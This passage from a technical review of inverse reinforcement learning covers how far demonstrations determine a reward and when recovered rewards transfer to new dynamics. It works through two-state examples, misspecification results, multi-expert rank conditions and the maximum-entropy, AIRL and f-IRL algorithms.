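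Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one value of V for each state.

The formula contains only the expert's policy, the dynamics, the constants α and γ, and a freely chosen V. A programmer with a perfect clone of the expert and a model of the dynamics could therefore write down the whole set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour without running an IRL algorithm. To choose one of them, the programmer needs information beyond the expert's behaviour in that environment.

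### Two states and two rewards

The choice of V can matter a lot when the environment changes. Suppose there are two states, A and B. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "switch" moves it to the other state. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1. The expert switches with probability 0.8 in A and stays with probability 0.8 in B, so its next state is B 80 percent of the time.

The reward has four degrees of freedom, and the policy fixes two of them. Of the remaining two, one only adds the same constant to every reward, and the other is the difference V(B) − V(A).

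The simplest choice is to set V to zero everywhere. The reward is then log π, which is −0.22 for the action the expert prefers in each state and −1.61 for the other.

Alternatively, we could require the reward to depend only on the state. In A, the formula must then give the same result for both actions:

log 0.2 + V(A) − 0.9 V(A) = log 0.8 + V(A) − 0.9 V(B)

This gives V(B) − V(A) = (log 4)/0.9, or about 1.54, and the two actions in B give the same equation. By the formula, the reward for being in B is also 1.54 higher than the reward for being in A. As a check, moving to B instead of A earns an extra 1.54 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 1.54 = log 4 now, so B is exp(log 4) = 4 times as likely as A.

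| State and action | Expert's probability | log π reward | State-only reward | Leads to | Leads to, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0 | A | B |
| A, switch | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 | B | A |
| B, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.54 | B | B |
| B, switch | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.54 | A | A |

In the original environment, training on either reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly. We now swap the effects of the two actions in A, as in the last column, and train a new agent on each reward with the same entropy bonus.

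Under the log π reward, V = 0 is still the solution, because the formula with V = 0 does not involve the dynamics, so the optimal policy is unchanged. In A the agent still picks "switch" 80 percent of the time, which now keeps it in A. It leaves each state with probability 0.2 per step, so in the long run it spends half its time in B. The agent trained on the state-only reward learns to pick "stay" in A and spends 80 percent of its time in B, as the expert did. The difference is larger without the entropy bonus, because an agent that starts in A never leaves it under the log π reward but goes straight to B and remains there under the state-only reward.

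The log π reward is the cloned policy in another form, so it transfers to new dynamics exactly as well as a perfect clone would.

Either reward could be right, because the demonstrations would be the same whether the expert wanted to be in B or cared about the actions themselves. If it wanted to be in B, the state-only reward correctly predicts what it would do after the swap. If it cared about the actions, as a dancer cares about the steps and not where they lead, it would keep picking "switch" in A, as the log π reward predicts.

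The example is consistent with the proof that shaping is harmless under every dynamics. The two rewards differ by V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which has the form of a shaping term with Φ = −V, but the expectation uses the expert's dynamics. For "switch" in A, the state-only reward therefore includes V(B), even after the swap, when "switch" leads to A. If the term had used the actual next state, it would have contained V(A) instead, and the new agent would have ended up with the old policy again.

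If the reward can also depend on the next state, demonstrations determine even less about it. Skalse and colleagues show that a noisy expert's policy then determines only each action's average reward over its possible next states, up to shaping. Transitions that cannot happen may have any reward. In the example, before the swap, "stay" could not lead from A to B, and "switch" could not keep the agent in A. The demonstrations therefore do not constrain the rewards of these two transitions, which are the only ones possible from A after the swap.

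### When the model of the expert is wrong

The formula's accuracy depends on how well the entropy-regularised model behind it describes the expert. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the model of the expert an IRL method can tolerate, assuming unlimited data.

An incorrect α does not change the ranking of policies. If the learner's α is twice the true value, doubling V as well doubles every term of the formula, so the method finds the same set of rewards multiplied by 2. Skalse and Abate prove that for the entropy-regularised model, an incorrect α is the only kind of error that always preserves the full ranking.

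In practice it may be enough to get the best policy right, and whether a learner can do this depends on how it models the expert. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where β is a constant and Q* is the return from taking the action and then behaving perfectly. The expert makes random mistakes but plans as if it would make none later. A learner that assumes this model finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the real expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact pattern of its mistakes. A driver who habitually brakes too late fails this condition, because late braking is that driver's most frequent action. If the learner instead assumes a perfect expert, any error by the real expert breaks this guarantee.

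None of these models can guarantee the right optimal policy if the learner is wrong about the dynamics. Suppose the learner's model of the two-state environment swaps the actions in both states. An expert who heads for B then appears to head for A, and the recovered state-only reward is 1.54 higher for A than for B.

An incorrect discount factor can be just as damaging, which surprised Skalse and Abate because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose the expert's γ is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8. The learner may return log π(a|s) + V(s) − 0.8 E[V(s′)] for any V. With the true γ, V(s) − 0.9 E[V(s′)] would be shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the remaining 0.1 E[V(s′)] rewards reaching s′. If V(A) is 50 and V(B) is 0, each move to A gets an extra reward of 5, which outweighs the 1.39 by which log π is higher for moving to B. The optimal policy for this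 reward, with γ at 0.9, is therefore to go to A and stay there.

This is a worst case. The leftover reward equals the error in γ multiplied by V, so it is small when V is small. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct γ will usually give nearly correct policies, though their 2022 analysis covers only exact agreement. They also note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. With the state-only restriction, a γ of 0.8 would put B above A by 1.73 instead of 1.54, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

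People depart from the standard models in known ways. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites psychological evidence that people do not discount the future at a constant rate and often care about risk as well as average outcomes. It also cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which an incorrect model of the expert could produce large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Skalse and Abate add that such errors matter less for imitation than for finding out what someone wants.

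### Experts with unknown biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner cannot infer both the expert's reward and the expert's biases from demonstrations without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. Their first theorem, which is almost trivial, is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. So whatever a learner does, it may lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

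Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they find that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One pairs a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Another pairs a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a greedy planner, which maximizes only the immediate reward. Each takes only a few lines of code beyond a description of the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description, because applying the planner to the reward reproduces the policy.

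Favouring simpler explanations of a person's behaviour does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. Any sensible account of the person's goals and biases can be changed by reversing both the reward and the planner. The reversed account describes someone who wants the opposite of everything and is systematically bad at getting it. It predicts the same behaviour as the original and is about equally simple. Observing the person in more environments does not help, since the reversed account fits there too.

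Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Their theorem depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account is very short. They consider only languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs.

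They conclude that IRL needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. The entropy-regularised model is one such assumption. It fixes the planner, which rules out the planner that ignores the reward and the one that pursues its opposite. But it does not rule out log π, a reward that merely restates the policy. Under this reward every state has the same value, so the expert has no reason to look ahead, and the reward plays the same role as the one paired with the greedy planner.

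### Assumptions and data that narrow the set

An IRL algorithm needs some way to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, from the documentation of the econirl software library, gives the example of IQ-Learn, which learns Q and calculates a reward from it. IQ-Learn's measure of fit is the same for every choice of V, so the reward it returns is determined by a penalty added to keep training stable or the reward small. There is no reason to expect that reward to match the expert's.

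It is better to assume a state-only reward, because the demonstrations can contradict that assumption. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits the demonstrations if and only if a single function V makes the formula independent of the action in every state. Suppose the expert in the two-state example went to B 80 percent of the time from A but only 60 percent of the time from B. V(B) − V(A) would then have to be 1.54 to fit the choices in A and (log 1.5)/0.9, or 0.45, to fit those in B, so no state-only reward fits both. Meeting the condition does not prove the assumption, because the original expert meets it even if it cared only about the actions.

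A known deadline can also distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the expert has a fixed number of steps and nothing afterwards counts. On the last step, an expert with the state-only reward has no reason to prefer either action and picks each half the time, while an expert with the log π reward still chooses 80 to 20. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, prove that such observations can determine a reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the reward at the end is known, and the environment offers enough different routes through its states.

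Another option is to observe a second expert who has the same reward but faces different dynamics, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Researchers can also ask people to compare short stretches of behaviour. In the two-state example, they could show one step where the agent stays in A and another where it switches to B. Under the state-only reward both steps earn 0, so a noisy judge would choose each half the time. Under the log π reward the judge would choose switching 80% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between stretches of any length determine the reward for every possible transition. If people compare only complete runs from the start, researchers cannot rule out some forms of shaping.

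The proof assumes that people make errors, and that the frequency of each choice depends in a precise way on the difference in total reward. Judges who made no errors would show only which option is better, as a perfect expert does. The proof also assumes that people judge each step by its own reward and ignore where it leads. A judge who favours the switch because B is a good place to be would make the state-only reward look like the log π reward. V introduces the same confusion between immediate and future reward in demonstrations.

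## When theory says a recovered reward carries over to new dynamics

A recovered reward carries over to a new environment if a policy trained on it there does well by the expert's true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. Write r* for the true reward, r̂ for the recovered one and P for the new dynamics. Let π* be the best policy for r* under P, and π̂ the best policy for r̂ under P. The *suboptimality* of r̂ under P is

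L(r̂, P) = G(π*) − G(π̂)

where G is the return under P on the true reward, including the entropy bonus if the model has one. A recovered reward is *ε-transferable* to a set of dynamics if its suboptimality is at most ε for every P in the set.

The definition assumes that the learner can find the best policy for r̂, so any loss comes from the reward and not from poor training. The comparison is with the best policy in the new environment. A small ε therefore shows that the reward is good, but not that training on it works better than reusing a copy of the expert's old policy.

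Demonstrations from one environment determine a noisy expert's reward only up to potential shaping computed with that environment's dynamics. Guaranteeing that the recovered reward transfers to new dynamics requires something more, such as an assumption about the reward, demonstrations from a second environment, or a limit on how much the dynamics change.

### Assuming that only states matter

The best-known result comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the true reward depends only on the state, and they restrict the recovered reward in the same way. They also require every state in the expert's environment to be linked to every other, which is called the *decomposability condition*. Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects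 them. According to their Theorem 5.1, a state-only reward that explains the expert in such an environment has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics.

The proof starts with two rewards that both fit the expert, which must differ by f(s) − γE[f(s′)] for some function f of the state. Neither reward depends on the action, so E[f(s′)] must be the same for every action available in s. If each action leads to exactly one next state, f must then have the same value at all the states that can follow s. Because the links connect all the states in the environment, f is constant, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

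Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is optimal if all runs last equally long, as the theory assumes. If a run ends when the agent reaches a goal, adding 1 to the reward at every step can make it worthwhile for the agent to delay reaching the goal.

To see why the links matter, suppose a piece on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step, so that it alternates between white and black. Each square is then linked only to squares of its own color. With γ at 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from every black one would not change the best moves, because the changes cancel when a white square is followed by a black one (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). In a new environment where the piece may stay put, it could collect the extra 9 at every step by staying on a white square. Fu and colleagues note that allowing the agent to stay put in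 the expert's environment can satisfy the condition.

The theorem is also stated for random dynamics, but there it is not enough for the states to be linked. Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, and the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The states are linked because either can follow either. But the actions have no effect, so an expert with a state-only reward picks them at random, and a reward of 1 for being in state 1 fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of −1 does. With random outcomes, a function f of the next state only has to agree across actions on average. The right requirement is therefore that only constant functions have, in every state, the same expected next value for all actions.

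Theorem 5.2 is the converse. If the true reward is state-only, a recovered reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also be state-only. Fu and colleagues prove it with an example in which an agent starts in S, goes to A by action a or to B by action b, and then returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of 1 for action a and −1 for action b produces the same behaviour. If the dynamics change so that action a leads to B, an agent trained on this action-based reward keeps choosing a and gets a true reward of −1 on every round trip. The theorem as worded also rules out recovered rewards that depend on the next state. This is too strong, because shaping that follows the actual next state is harmless under all dynamics.

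Neither theorem helps if the expert cares about actions, like a driver who avoids tolls or a robot designer who wants to save energy. Consider the two-state environment from the discussion of shaping, where the expert prefers B, and add a penalty c for each switch. With α = 1 and Δ = V(B) − V(A), the log-odds of heading for B are γΔ − c when the expert is in A and γΔ + c when it is in B. These would be equal under any state-only reward, so no such reward fits. An algorithm restricted to state-only rewards will return a compromise that omits the penalty, and an agent trained on it in another environment will switch as if there were no penalty. The poor fit would at least be a sign of the problem here, whereas the original example gives no such sign.

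### Observing the expert under two dynamics

A second environment can replace the assumption about states. Suppose the same expert, with the same reward, demonstrates under dynamics P₀ and P₁. Each set of demonstrations determines the reward up to shaping with its own dynamics, so an error can survive only if it has both forms at once:

V₀(s) − γ Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) V₀(s′) = V₁(s) − γ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) for every s and a

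Setting V₀ and V₁ to the same constant always solves this. If there is no other solution, the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this as a *rank condition*:

rank [ E − γP₀, E − γP₁ ] = 2n − 1

where n is the number of states and E is the matrix that copies a state's value to each of its actions. The combined matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown in V₀ and V₁. The rank cannot reach 2n because of the constant solution, so 2n − 1 is the best possible. The two-state environment and its version with the actions swapped in A meet the condition, so observing the expert in both would settle which reward it was pursuing.

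Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that determining the reward up to a constant is also necessary for exact transfer to a set of dynamics that allows small changes in every direction.

These results assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. The 2024 paper shows how badly a learner with finite data can go wrong by relying on the rank condition. In its example, the expert's reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. The first environment is the one above in which the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 regardless of the action. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β.

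Suppose the learner recovers the true reward with its sign reversed. In the first environment, the expert acts at random, which is exactly optimal for the reversed reward too. In the second, only one action has a special effect, so the expert falls short of optimal under the reversed reward by an amount that goes to zero as β does. Yet the rank condition holds for every β above zero. With β at 0.01, the expert picks action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.498, while an expert with the reversed reward would pick it with probability 0.502. The learner would have to observe about 50,000 choices in state 0 for that gap to equal two standard errors.

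The reversed reward does real damage in a third environment. There, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, action 1 takes it to state 1, and it can never leave state 1. An agent trained on the reversed reward stays in state 0 with probability 0.96 at each step. Its return from there is 5.9, including the entropy bonus, where the best policy gets 15.5. Half of all runs start in state 1, where the agent's choices make no difference, so the average loss is about 4.81. (The formula printed in the paper lets the agent return to state 0 only from state 1, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The environment described here reproduces the reported figure.)

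### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use angles instead of a yes-or-no condition, which cannot distinguish two environments that barely differ from two that differ a lot. Each reward is a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The rewards that fit one expert form a flat surface through the true reward, and the dynamics set the surface's tilt. A second expert gives a second surface, and the true reward lies where the two cross. With finite data, each surface thickens into a slab. The slabs overlap little if they cross at a wide angle, but if they are almost parallel, the overlap stretches far from the true reward. In the example above, it reaches the reversed reward.

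In many dimensions, it takes several angles to describe how two surfaces are tilted relative to each other. The first *principal angle* is the smallest angle between any direction in one surface and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. For shaping, the first angle is always zero, because both surfaces contain the direction that adds a constant to every reward. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle, θ, is above zero.

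Their Theorem 3.10 turns the angle into a guarantee. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, that reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ/2) )

The constants η and σ depend on the size of the environment, the discount factor and the entropy bonus. The proof has three steps:

1. If an expert is within ε̂ of optimal, the recovered reward lies within √(2ε̂/σ) of that expert's surface.
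2. By trigonometry, a point this close to both surfaces is at most √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ/2) from the true reward, ignoring a constant.
3. A reward at distance x from the true one costs at most x²/(2η) under any dynamics.

The bound is about 66 times worse when the angle is 10 degrees instead of 90, and about 6,600 times worse when it is 1 degree.

The bound shows which quantities matter but is far too loose for planning an experiment. With two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a uniform starting distribution, γ at 0.9 and α at 1, the published formula multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁸, even at the ideal angle of 90 degrees. Much of this comes from a term that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) and 1/α, because an expert who almost never takes some action reveals little about its reward. Rewards are therefore harder to recover from a nearly perfect expert than from a moderately erratic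 one. Using the Tsallis entropy as the measure of randomness removes the exponential, but the factor in this example still exceeds 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and leave open when they can be improved.

### Staying close to the expert's environment

With a single expert and no restriction on the reward, some error is unavoidable, but it may be small if the new dynamics resemble the old. In Theorem 3.11, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound it by

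ε = (2/η) · max( 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θₘ )

where D is the largest distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible, and θₘ is the largest principal angle between the old dynamics and the new. For learning from two experts a wide angle is good, because their demonstrations then complement each other. Here the learner wants a narrow one, so that errors invisible in the old environment stay invisible in the new.

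A large change in the transition probabilities can leave this angle at zero. For example, if the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 for every state and action, and this drops to 0.25 everywhere, the angle is zero because shifting the probabilities by the same amounts for every state and action doesn't alter the set of harmless reward changes. In general, the sine of the angle is at most the change in the dynamics times a factor that includes γ/(1 − γ). This term is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99, so the guarantee covers only much smaller changes in tasks with long horizons.

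Theorem 3.11 gives no reason to recover a reward instead of cloning the expert. It covers every reward in the learner's class that fits the expert. One reward that fits is α log π, and the two-state example showed that it transfers exactly as well as a perfect clone. The same bound therefore applies to a learner that uses the clone in the new environment.

### Choosing which environments to observe

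Since two environments can be nearly useless together, it helps to choose them well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that can choose, in each round, which environment from a fixed list the expert demonstrates in next. This suits a laboratory that can easily change an object's friction or mass but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner has to estimate the weights.

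For each environment, they calculate how much the best policy would change if the reward weights moved slightly in a given direction. If the policy changes a lot, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights along that direction. No number of demonstrations from that environment will help if the policy does not change at all, which happens when the change in weights amounts to potential shaping or affects only rewards in states the expert cannot reach.

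The learner starts by cycling through the list until its estimate is reliable. It then always picks the environment whose best policy depends most on the directions the data so far leave uncertain. This dependence also bounds the transfer error in that environment, so the learner sends the expert where its current reward has the weakest guarantee.

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, Theorem 3.6 bounds the suboptimality in every environment on the list by a quantity proportional, up to logarithms, to

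d* · d / (n m)

Here d is the number of independent directions that the listed environments together reveal, and d* is a similar number adjusted for noise in the demonstrations. The length of the list does not appear in the bound. For a learner that keeps cycling through the list, Villin and colleagues can guarantee only a bound that has the length of the list in place of d, so with 100 environments and 10 directions, 100 replaces 10. The rate is also faster than in the two-expert analysis. Reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many demonstrations, compared with about a hundred times as many to reduce ε̂ tenfold in that analysis.

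For an environment that is not on the list, Theorem 3.7 adds a second term:

suboptimality ≤ (a term that shrinks as 1/(n m)) + C · g(P) · B²

In this formula, C is a constant and B is the maximum allowed length of the weight vector. The factor g(P) measures how strongly the best policy under P depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. For example, suppose a certain room is locked in all the available buildings. The demonstrations contain no information about the value of being in that room, so the learner has to guess it. If the room is open in a new building, the guess affects the policy. Correcting it requires adding a building where the room is open to the list, because neither more demonstrations from the old buildings nor a better choice among them would help.

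The initial cycling phase is the weak point of the theory. The length that suffices depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. The information the learner needs before it can stop cycling grows with the fourth power of run length, so doubling the run multiplies it by about 16. Villin and colleagues simply devote a third of the budget to this phase in their experiments.

### One source, one target and a convention

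Often there is only one set of demonstrations and one place to use the result. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of driving demonstrations from a closed test track and a car meant for city streets. They choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations by using an *anchor*, a convention that fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. They do not try to find out which reward is true. In a medical task, the anchor might be that giving no treatment always earns zero.

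Such a convention removes the ambiguity, but the choice of convention affects how the agent behaves under the new dynamics. If the reward for "switch" is fixed at zero in both states of the two-state environment, the reward that fits the demonstrations is −0.73 for staying in A and 0.73 for staying in B. After the swap in A, an agent trained on this reward picks "stay" there 55 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the log π reward and 80 percent for the state-only reward. All three rewards fit the original demonstrations perfectly. An anchor is therefore a substantive claim about the expert, like the state-only assumption, and the demonstrations alone cannot confirm it.

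Hao and colleagues analyze the statistical errors that arise once the anchor is in place. The obvious two-stage method estimates the reward from the source data, freezes it, and then solves the control problem in the target. Any misfit from the first stage carries directly into the target's reward. They instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of that misfit, at least to first order. Errors in estimating the two sets of dynamics remain, and Hao and colleagues caution that the joint method is not guaranteed to do better in every finite sample.

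They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, changing how patients respond in the target. With 2,500 source episodes, the joint method cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss in return fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the more accurate values hardly changed the treatment decisions. This loss is measured relative to the anchored reward, so the experiment doesn't test the anchor itself.

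The guarantee from Hao and colleagues requires the demonstrations to cover the states and actions that matter in the target environment. This is hard to satisfy in transfer, because new dynamics may push the agent into situations the expert never met. The bound also improves slowly with more data. It limits the squared error in the values by terms that shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so the bound on the loss in return shrinks as n^(−1/4), and a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as much data from both environments. Villin and colleagues need no such coverage assumption, but unlike Hao and colleagues, they can request new demonstrations.

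### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what a learner should do when nobody can justify an anchor and no second environment is available. The paper groups existing methods by how those methods treat the set of fitting rewards. Many algorithms return any member of the set, which works only if they happen to pick a good one. A learner can instead choose the policy whose worst loss over the set is smallest, but this may be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. The set is also unbounded, so every policy has an infinite worst loss unless the size of the rewards is arbitrarily limited.

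Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over many rewards equals its return on the average reward. The best return available under each reward does not depend on the policy chosen. To minimise the average loss, the learner therefore only has to find the average of the fitting rewards, which they call the *centroid*, and train on that. They derive a formula for the centroid and an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations alone.

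An average over rewards depends on how they are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that the natural choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some policies before the expert has demonstrated anything. For example, if one door leads to a single prize and another to a choice of three, and each prize has a random value while the doors themselves carry no reward, the best of the three beats the single prize three times out of four. Equal weighting therefore implies a 75 percent chance that the expert will use the second door. Lazzati and Metelli propose weights without this bias.

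The centroid is a sensible default without other information, but it minimises the average loss over hypothetical experts who would all have behaved the same way. The loss for the actual expert can still be large.

### Conditions that real tasks seldom meet

The guarantees for learning from several environments apply to *tabular* problems, which have a finite list of states. A walking robot's joint angles vary continuously, and a car's camera can produce too many different images to list. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds also get worse as the number of states grows. Both their paper and the one by Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

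Villin and colleagues also simplify the problem by assuming that the reward is linear in features known in advance, so their theorems don't cover rewards that depend on anything else. They suggest learning the features with a neural network and applying their method to its last layer, but they have not tried it. Modern IRL usually trains the whole network, as Wu and colleagues did for the Cassie robot, and none of these bounds apply in that case.

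The theorems also assume that the expert's temperature α is known. In one environment, a wrong value only rescales the reward. The problem is more serious with several demonstrators, because their temperatures may differ. If one driver is twice as erratic as another, a learner that assumes the same α for both will infer rewards half as large from the erratic one, and no single reward will fit both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for experts who depart from the model, but their guarantee then includes an extra term that grows with the departure and does not shrink with more demonstrations. Villin and colleagues include a similar term for a wrong temperature.

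Finally, the expert must already behave optimally, apart from random slips, in every environment where it demonstrates. A driver demonstrating in an unfamiliar city will take wrong turns out of ignorance, and the learner will mistake these for preferences. Retraining a programmed expert in each simulator avoids this problem but requires the true reward.

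## Algorithms that return a reward, and tests of training on it afresh

The transfer guarantees apply to a fixed reward, and GAIL's reward approaches a constant as the learner comes to match the expert. Other algorithms also match distributions, but they use the mismatch between learner and expert to update the reward. Once the learner matches the expert, the updates stop and the reward keeps its values.

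### Expert averages minus learner averages

Maximum-entropy IRL is the standard example. It looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely, assuming an entropy-regularised expert. If the dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting and every run starts in the same state, such an expert produces a run τ with probability

p(τ) = exp( r(τ)/α ) / Z

Here r(τ) is the total reward along the run, and Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)/α) over all possible runs. Raising the reward on a demonstrated run makes the numerator larger, but it also increases Z. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the reward's parameters gives

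gradient = (1/α) × ( expert's average of Σₜ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) − learner's average of Σₜ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) )

The learner here is the policy that maximizes the current reward plus the entropy bonus. The learner's average comes from differentiating log Z. With random dynamics, the formula for p(τ) changes, but the gradient keeps this form.

If the reward is a separate number for each state-action pair, the gradient for a pair is proportional to the expert's expected number of visits minus the learner's. In the earlier example of a single decision, the expert picks A 80 percent of the time and α is 1. Both rewards start at zero, so the learner initially picks A half the time. The first step, with a step size of 1, adds 0.3 to the reward for A and subtracts 0.3 from the reward for B. The learner now picks A 65 percent of the time, so the next step is smaller. After three steps the rewards differ by 1.08, and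 the gradient falls to zero as the difference approaches log 4, about 1.39.

This is the dual ascent that Ho and Ermon objected to because it takes so much computation. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) explain its advantage in *f-IRL*. In maximum-entropy IRL, the learner is always the best policy for the current reward, so training a new policy on the final reward should reproduce the learner. GAIL instead keeps the discriminator as the best response to the current learner, so nothing guarantees that a new policy trained on the final discriminator would match that learner.

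### AIRL's two-part discriminator

Fu and colleagues wanted a fixed reward without solving a full reinforcement learning problem at each step. Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), alternates between discriminator and policy updates as GAIL does, but it restricts the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp( f(s, a) ) / ( exp( f(s, a) ) + π(a|s) )

The program fills in π(a|s), the learner's probability of the action, and trains only f. When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs D = 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D equals 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π, so f must equal log π, which still holds information about the expert.

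Unfortunately, this f is the log π reward from the two-state example, which is a clone in another form. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a potential h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

In the two-state example, f has to reproduce the four values of log π. It does if g is 0 in A and 1.54 in B, and h is 16.09 in A and 17.63 in B. For example, the value of f for switching from A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 17.63 − 16.09 = −0.22. After training, the user discards h and keeps g, which here is the state-only reward. Fu and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their transfer theorem, if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal value function, each up to a constant. If g may also depend on the action, the split between g and h is ambiguous, because g = log π with h = 0 fits equally well.

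During training, the learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, so the learner maximises f with an entropy bonus.

Fu and colleagues checked the recovered reward directly in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward, up to a constant, when g could depend only on the state, but returned a shaped version of it when g could also depend on the action.

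Ni and colleagues object that AIRL follows the maximum-entropy gradient only once the learner already matches the expert. Suppose the discriminator trains to its optimum before then. Writing πᴱ for the expert's policy and dᴱ for its state distribution, f becomes

f(s, a) = log πᴱ(a|s) + log( dᴱ(s) / d(s) )

The second term depends on which states the learner currently visits, so f is still partly a temporary training signal. This term disappears when the two state distributions match. In practice they never match exactly, so some of the temporary signal may end up in the reward the user keeps.

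### How f-IRL changes the reward

Ni and colleagues' own algorithm, f-IRL, starts from the state distribution. The reward r(s) depends only on the state, and in the theory the learner is always the best entropy-regularised policy for that reward. Changing the reward therefore changes the learner's state distribution d(s). The aim is to find the reward that brings d(s) as close as possible to the expert's distribution dᴱ(s), as measured by an *f-divergence*:

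L = Σₛ d(s) f( u(s) ), with u(s) = dᴱ(s) / d(s)

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, unrelated to the f in AIRL's discriminator. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL divergence, and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse.

To find the gradient, we first need to know how the state distribution responds to the reward. If the reward for a state s* goes up slightly, runs through s* become more likely, and so do visits to the other states on those runs. Let n(s) be the number of visits to s in a run of T steps. The derivative of d(s) with respect to r(s*) is

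cov( n(s), n(s*) ) / (αT)

where the covariance is over the learner's runs. It is positive if runs that often visit s* also tend to visit s, and negative if runs tend to visit one or the other.

We also need to know how the divergence responds to d(s). Differentiating d(s) f( dᴱ(s)/d(s) ) gives

h_f(u) = f(u) − u f′(u)

Combining the two with the chain rule gives the gradient that f-IRL uses:

gradient = (1/αT) cov( Σₜ h_f(u(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) )

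The function h_f converts the ratio u into a score for each state, and the score always falls as u rises. A run through states that the expert visits more often than the learner therefore has a low total score. Moving against the gradient raises the reward on such runs and lowers it on runs with a high total. The choice of divergence decides which mismatches count most:

| Divergence | h_f(u) | Expert visits a tenth as often (u = 0.1) | Equally often (u = 1) | Ten times as often (u = 10) |
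|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −u | −0.1 | −1 | −10 |
| Reverse KL | 1 − log u | 3.3 | 1 | −1.3 |
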